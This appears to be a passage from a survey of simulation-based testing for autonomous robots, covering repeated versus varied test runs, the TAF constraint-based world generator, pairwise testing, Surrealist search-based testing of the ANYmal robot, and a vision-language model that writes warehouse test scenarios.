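Repeating a test exposes inconsistent verdicts, but it takes time that testers could spend on a new field. Robert, Guiochet and Waeselynck studied this trade-off in *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation*, again with a Naïo weeding robot. They concluded that, in this case, varying the worlds and missions triggered faults more efficiently than repeating runs. They also proposed that other teams use their experimental method to measure how non-determinism affects their own robots.

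An example with invented numbers shows why variety can help. Suppose that in one world out of five, a fault appears in half of the runs, and that it never appears in the other worlds. A tester has time for five runs.

- **Five runs in one random world:** the world must be one of the susceptible ones, and at least one run must then fail. The probability is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 0.19.
- **One run in each of five random worlds:** each run has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of failing. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

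Both plans produce an average of 0.5 failing runs. Under the first plan, the tester sees the same fault several times in one out of five choices of world and never sees it in the other four. If testers pick worlds at random and the runs are independent, the varied plan is always at least as likely to catch a given fault. The two plans are equally likely to catch it only when the fault is equally likely in every world.

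In the published Oz counts, the robot failed at least once in 48 of the 80 test cases, so running one randomly chosen case five times had a 60% chance of showing a failure. The average failure rate was 48%, so running five random cases once each would have had about a 96% chance. These figures cover failures of any kind, most of which involved the U-turn, and the advantage of spreading runs across cases could be quite different for a rarer fault.

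Repetition is still useful once a tester has found a failure. If a fault appears in half the runs of a test case, one pass after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired software would also pass half the time. It would pass five runs in a row only about 3% of the time. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran 5,480 configurations of simulated indoor navigation 20 times each to separate systematic failures from chance ones, which a single run per configuration cannot do.

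The value of testing in varied fields also depends on how much the generator varies them. Five fields that differ only in the position of a few leeks will tend to trigger the same faults, so testing the robot in all five is little better than testing it five times in one.

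## Generating test worlds automatically: TAF, the Dino robot and a road crossing

The Oz study used a generator written for crop fields, and a different robot would have needed a different one. Guiochet's group therefore built a general tool, TAF (Testing Automation Framework), which generates whatever kind of structured data a tester describes. *TAF: a tool for diverse and constrained test case generation* (Robert, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it on crop fields, bitmap images, tree structures and a population of taxpayers.

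LAAS-CNRS's *Critical autonomous systems* calls the complexity of test environments a major stumbling block for simulation testing. TAF generates valid worlds automatically, but a person still has to write the model.

### From a template to a field

The tester writes the world model in a text file called a template. The user manual *TAF* (Bouziat, Guiochet and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a weeding robot. In this template, a field has one kind of vegetable and 1 to 40 rows, each 10 to 100 metres long. Leeks have a weight of 7 and cabbages 5, so leeks are more likely to be chosen. For numbers, the tester can choose a uniform distribution, a normal one, or different weights for different parts of the range.

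The template also lists constraints. Each row's length may differ from that of the previous row by at most 10%. If L(i) is the length of row i, this means:

0.9 × L(i−1) ≤ L(i) ≤ 1.1 × L(i−1)

The first and last rows must satisfy the same rule, so that small differences cannot add up to a field with 20-metre rows on one side and 90-metre rows on the other. Another constraint links the field to the mission by requiring the robot to start on the row's outer side if there is only one row.

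The simplest way to generate such a field would be to pick every length at random and discard invalid fields. But if all lengths between 10 and 100 metres are equally likely, two neighbouring rows satisfy the 10% rule only about 12% of the time. About one three-row field in 62 would be valid. With ten rows, fewer than one in four million would be valid, even without the rule about the first and last rows.

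TAF avoids this waste by passing the constraints to Z3, a constraint solver. Z3 takes a set of equations, inequalities and logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or determines that none exist. A programmer could instead pick each length within 10% of the one before, which would satisfy the basic rule. But the last row might then fail to match the first, and every new constraint would need another workaround.

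A solver only has to find one valid field, however, and it may find very similar ones each time. To make the fields varied, TAF combines the solver with random sampling. Guiochet's slides show the procedure:

1. TAF picks a parameter, draws a random value for it and turns that value into an extra constraint.
2. Z3 checks whether the problem still has a solution. If it does, TAF adds another random constraint.
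3. When the constraints finally contradict each other, TAF removes the last one.
4. TAF repeats all this a set number of times, keeps the best attempt and solves it.

TAF also groups parameters that depend on one another and spreads the extra constraints across these groups. Otherwise, it might add many constraints on row lengths and none on the choice of vegetable.

Some values still end up at the edge of what the rules allow. In a sample field on the slides, the first four rows are 44.99, 40.82, 44.90 and 49.39 metres long. The third and fourth are each 10% longer than the row before, the maximum allowed. Extreme values are often useful in testing, but a tester who wanted typical fields would have to check for them.

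The number of rows also varies, so TAF can't write a constraint on the length of row 7 until it has determined that row 7 will exist. It therefore works through the template level by level, from the outer elements to the ones inside them. If it finds no solution at one level, it returns to a higher level and tries again, up to a limit that the tester sets.

A tester can also fix some values, such as five rows of cabbages, and leave TAF to fill in the rest. The tester writes a short Python script that converts the result into files the simulator can read.

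The 2021 evaluation measured how long TAF took to generate 100 valid test cases and how many items it covered on a handmade list, such as each part of a parameter's range. Both measures concern the generated data, so someone would still have to run a robot in the varied fields to find out whether they reveal faults.

### Covering every pair of values

Random sampling does not guarantee that a particular combination will appear. Pairwise testing guarantees that every pair of values appears in at least one test. Suppose that a field can have rough ground or not, dense weeds or not, and missing plants or not. There are eight combinations, but four fields cover every pair:

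| Field | Rough ground | Dense weeds | Missing plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Two fields, one with none of these features and one with all three, would include every value, but neither would have rough ground without weeds. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten yes/no parameters have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values.

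*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) justifies the method on the grounds that most bugs in practice come from interactions among a few components. The four fields above would miss a fault that needs all three features at once, because none of them has all three.

According to the same paper, finding the smallest set of pairwise tests for yes/no parameters is easy, but it becomes NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every case quickly. Crop fields have many such restrictions and lack the fixed list of parameters that pairwise testing normally assumes. In 2021, Guiochet said that nobody had published a solution for this kind of data.

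*Pairwise Testing Revisited for Structured Data With Constraints* (Sartori, Waeselynck and Guiochet, 2023) extends the method to structured data. Its definition of a pair accounts for how many copies of an element exist and where each one is in the structure. For example, missing plants and poor alignment might occur in the same row, or one in each of two neighbouring rows. These are different situations for a robot driving between the two rows, but a plain list of parameter values would not distinguish them. A pair can also combine a value with a number of copies, such as leeks with exactly one row.

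The program adds constraints to the TAF template that require particular pairs, and TAF generates data that satisfies them. The program then checks which pairs the output has covered so far. Sartori, Waeselynck and Guiochet demonstrated this on a 3D scene for an agricultural robot and on the taxpayer data.

Row length is continuous, so a tester has to divide it into classes before counting pairs. If "long" means anything above 50 metres, a single 51-metre row counts as covering long rows, and a fault that appears only after 90 metres could easily be missed.

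### The Dino robot

*Integration of Test Generation Into Simulation-Based Platforms* (Sartori, Guiochet and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of TAF at two companies. One of them, Naïo, used it to test Dino, a larger weeding robot that straddles beds of vegetables.

In the setup shown in Guiochet's slides, TAF generated the worlds and missions, and Dino's software ran in a simulator that Naïo had developed. A separate oracle program analysed the logs, and another wrote the reports. Oz's testers had sorted failures by hand, so this automation was a considerable step towards routine testing.

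A company with such a platform still has to choose which worlds to run. Waeselynck lists several strategies, including selecting worlds for diversity, danger, agreement with real data or a mixture of these. If a tester models the worlds closely on a few real fields, a failure is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but the tester learns little about farms with other layouts.

### A road crossing

The other company was SICK, a German sensor manufacturer. In its system, fixed sensors monitor a road crossing, and software tracks the road users so that connected vehicles can receive their positions.

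A test world for this system needs traffic. In Waeselynck's slides, moving objects have a predefined behaviour with adjustable parameters. The parameters for a car that cuts in front of another, for example, are its speed, its distance from the other car when it starts to change lanes, and how long the lane change takes. A generator can vary these numbers the same way as row lengths.

Simulation is particularly convenient for testing a tracking system because the simulator can supply the true position of every object. Sartori's *3 steps for simulation-based testing*, from ETN-SAS, recommends keeping one log of what the system perceives and another of the true values. In its example of a weeding robot, the oracle reports a failure if the two positions differ by more than a safety threshold, such as 10 centimetres. At a real crossing, testers would need a separate, more accurate measuring system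 to get the true positions.

A road crossing has little in common with a vegetable field, so the trial shows that TAF can serve quite different test platforms.

Both trials involved much more than generating worlds. Sartori and colleagues describe designing the data models and automating the execution, logging and analysis. A general-purpose generator saves a company from writing its own, but the company still has to decide which worlds matter, connect the generator to its simulator, and write checks that distinguish a fault in the product from a fault in the test set-up.

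### Images, aircraft and positions

The group has since applied test generation to other kinds of systems. *SiMOOD* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2022) tests software that interprets camera images. It uses evolutionary testing, in which a program repeatedly modifies the test conditions and keeps the most useful variants. The images are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from those the software was trained on. This complements TAF's work on field layouts, because Oz's simulated cameras had produced perfect images and so missed the problem of one stake appearing as two.

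Version 2.0 of TAF, whose manual dates from January 2025, comes with examples from outside farming. One generates the paths of two aircraft to test a collision-avoidance system, with constraints that make the aircraft meet at some point. Random paths would rarely bring the aircraft close together, so most runs would be wasted. Constraints can therefore make a test dangerous as well as realistic, provided that the tester already knows which situations are dangerous.

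In 2026, Pella, Bouziat and colleagues wrote a LAAS report on generating test cases for geolocation fusion algorithms, which combine several sources of data to estimate a position. The report is part of the GEOSUR project, which LAAS-CNRS's project page lists as running until the end of December 2026.

### Searching for difficult worlds

TAF generates worlds without using information about how the robot behaves in them. A search-based tool runs the robot in a world, measures how close it came to failing and uses the result to choose the next world. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) used one such tool, Surrealist, to test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics makes for inspecting industrial sites.

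The search starts from a simple world made by hand, such as two boxes with a gap between them, and a mission to walk 10 metres. Surrealist moves, resizes or rotates the obstacles and runs the mission again. It looks for changes that reduce the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle, since a robot that passes very close is more likely to collide.

Surrealist generated 429 tests from five starting worlds for an experimental navigation algorithm. The robot reached its goal in 40.3% of them, and a safety function stopped it in another 42.2%. It had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests.

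That comparison favours the newer algorithm, because the tests had been generated to expose the older one's weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues therefore generated 422 tests against the newer algorithm too, and it succeeded in 68.3% of them. This was still much better than the older algorithm had done on the tests generated against it, so the improvement was probably real. These percentages don't measure how often ANYmal fails at work, because the search was designed to find difficult worlds.

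ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, though only three had used it directly. During field tests in the same period, engineers found two new types of failure, and the team then used Surrealist to generate more tests of each. One engineer wanted a further round of real-world testing to cover unforeseen interactions and the limits of the robot's onboard computers.

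Surrealist's focused search takes a lot of simulation time because it needs the result of each run before it can choose the next change. If each run took 15 minutes, a search of 400 successive runs would take more than four days. Non-determinism adds to the difficulty because the robot may pass close to a box by chance, and Surrealist may then keep modifying a world that is not especially difficult. TAF can generate a whole campaign before the first run, but many of those runs may use easy fields.

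A tester could also combine the two methods by using TAF to find a varied set of valid starting worlds and then searching for harder versions of each. One of the TAF 2.0 examples generates obstacles for Aerialist, the drone test bench on which Surrealist is built.

### Scenarios written by a vision-language model

Neither method is well suited to inventing plausible human behaviour, such as a warehouse worker who carries a box across the robot's route and then turns back. In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), Wu, Lu and colleagues used a vision-language model, an AI model that works with both text and images, to write such scenarios. They tested a wheeled robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics in a simulated warehouse.

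Their method, RVSG, gives GPT-4.1 a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement to violate, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model describes a scene, assigns tasks to two simulated people and plans their paths across a grid. It then checks its plan for inconsistencies. After each run, it uses the results to adjust the paths. RVSG also gives it earlier scenarios so that it can write different ones.

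Wu and colleagues compared this with the same model working without run results or memory. When the aim was to cause collisions, the robot's average distance to the nearest object fell on all five routes. On one route it fell from 3.0 to 0.7 metres, and the average number of times the robot ran into a person rose from 0.2 to 3.7. The effect was much smaller when the aim was to delay the robot, which took about 2% to 7% longer to reach its goal.

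RVSG's written scenarios were more varied than the baseline's in all 15 combinations of route and requirement. But the movements of the robot and the people were more varied in only 7 of the 15, and in none of the five that aimed at collisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the feedback narrowed the search, while the unguided model explored more widely.

Different descriptions can therefore lead to nearly the same test. The same could happen with TAF, which varies the parameters of a field without measuring how the robot moves through it. Two fields with different vegetables and row lengths may have very different parameters in the template, yet the robot may make the same U-turn in both.
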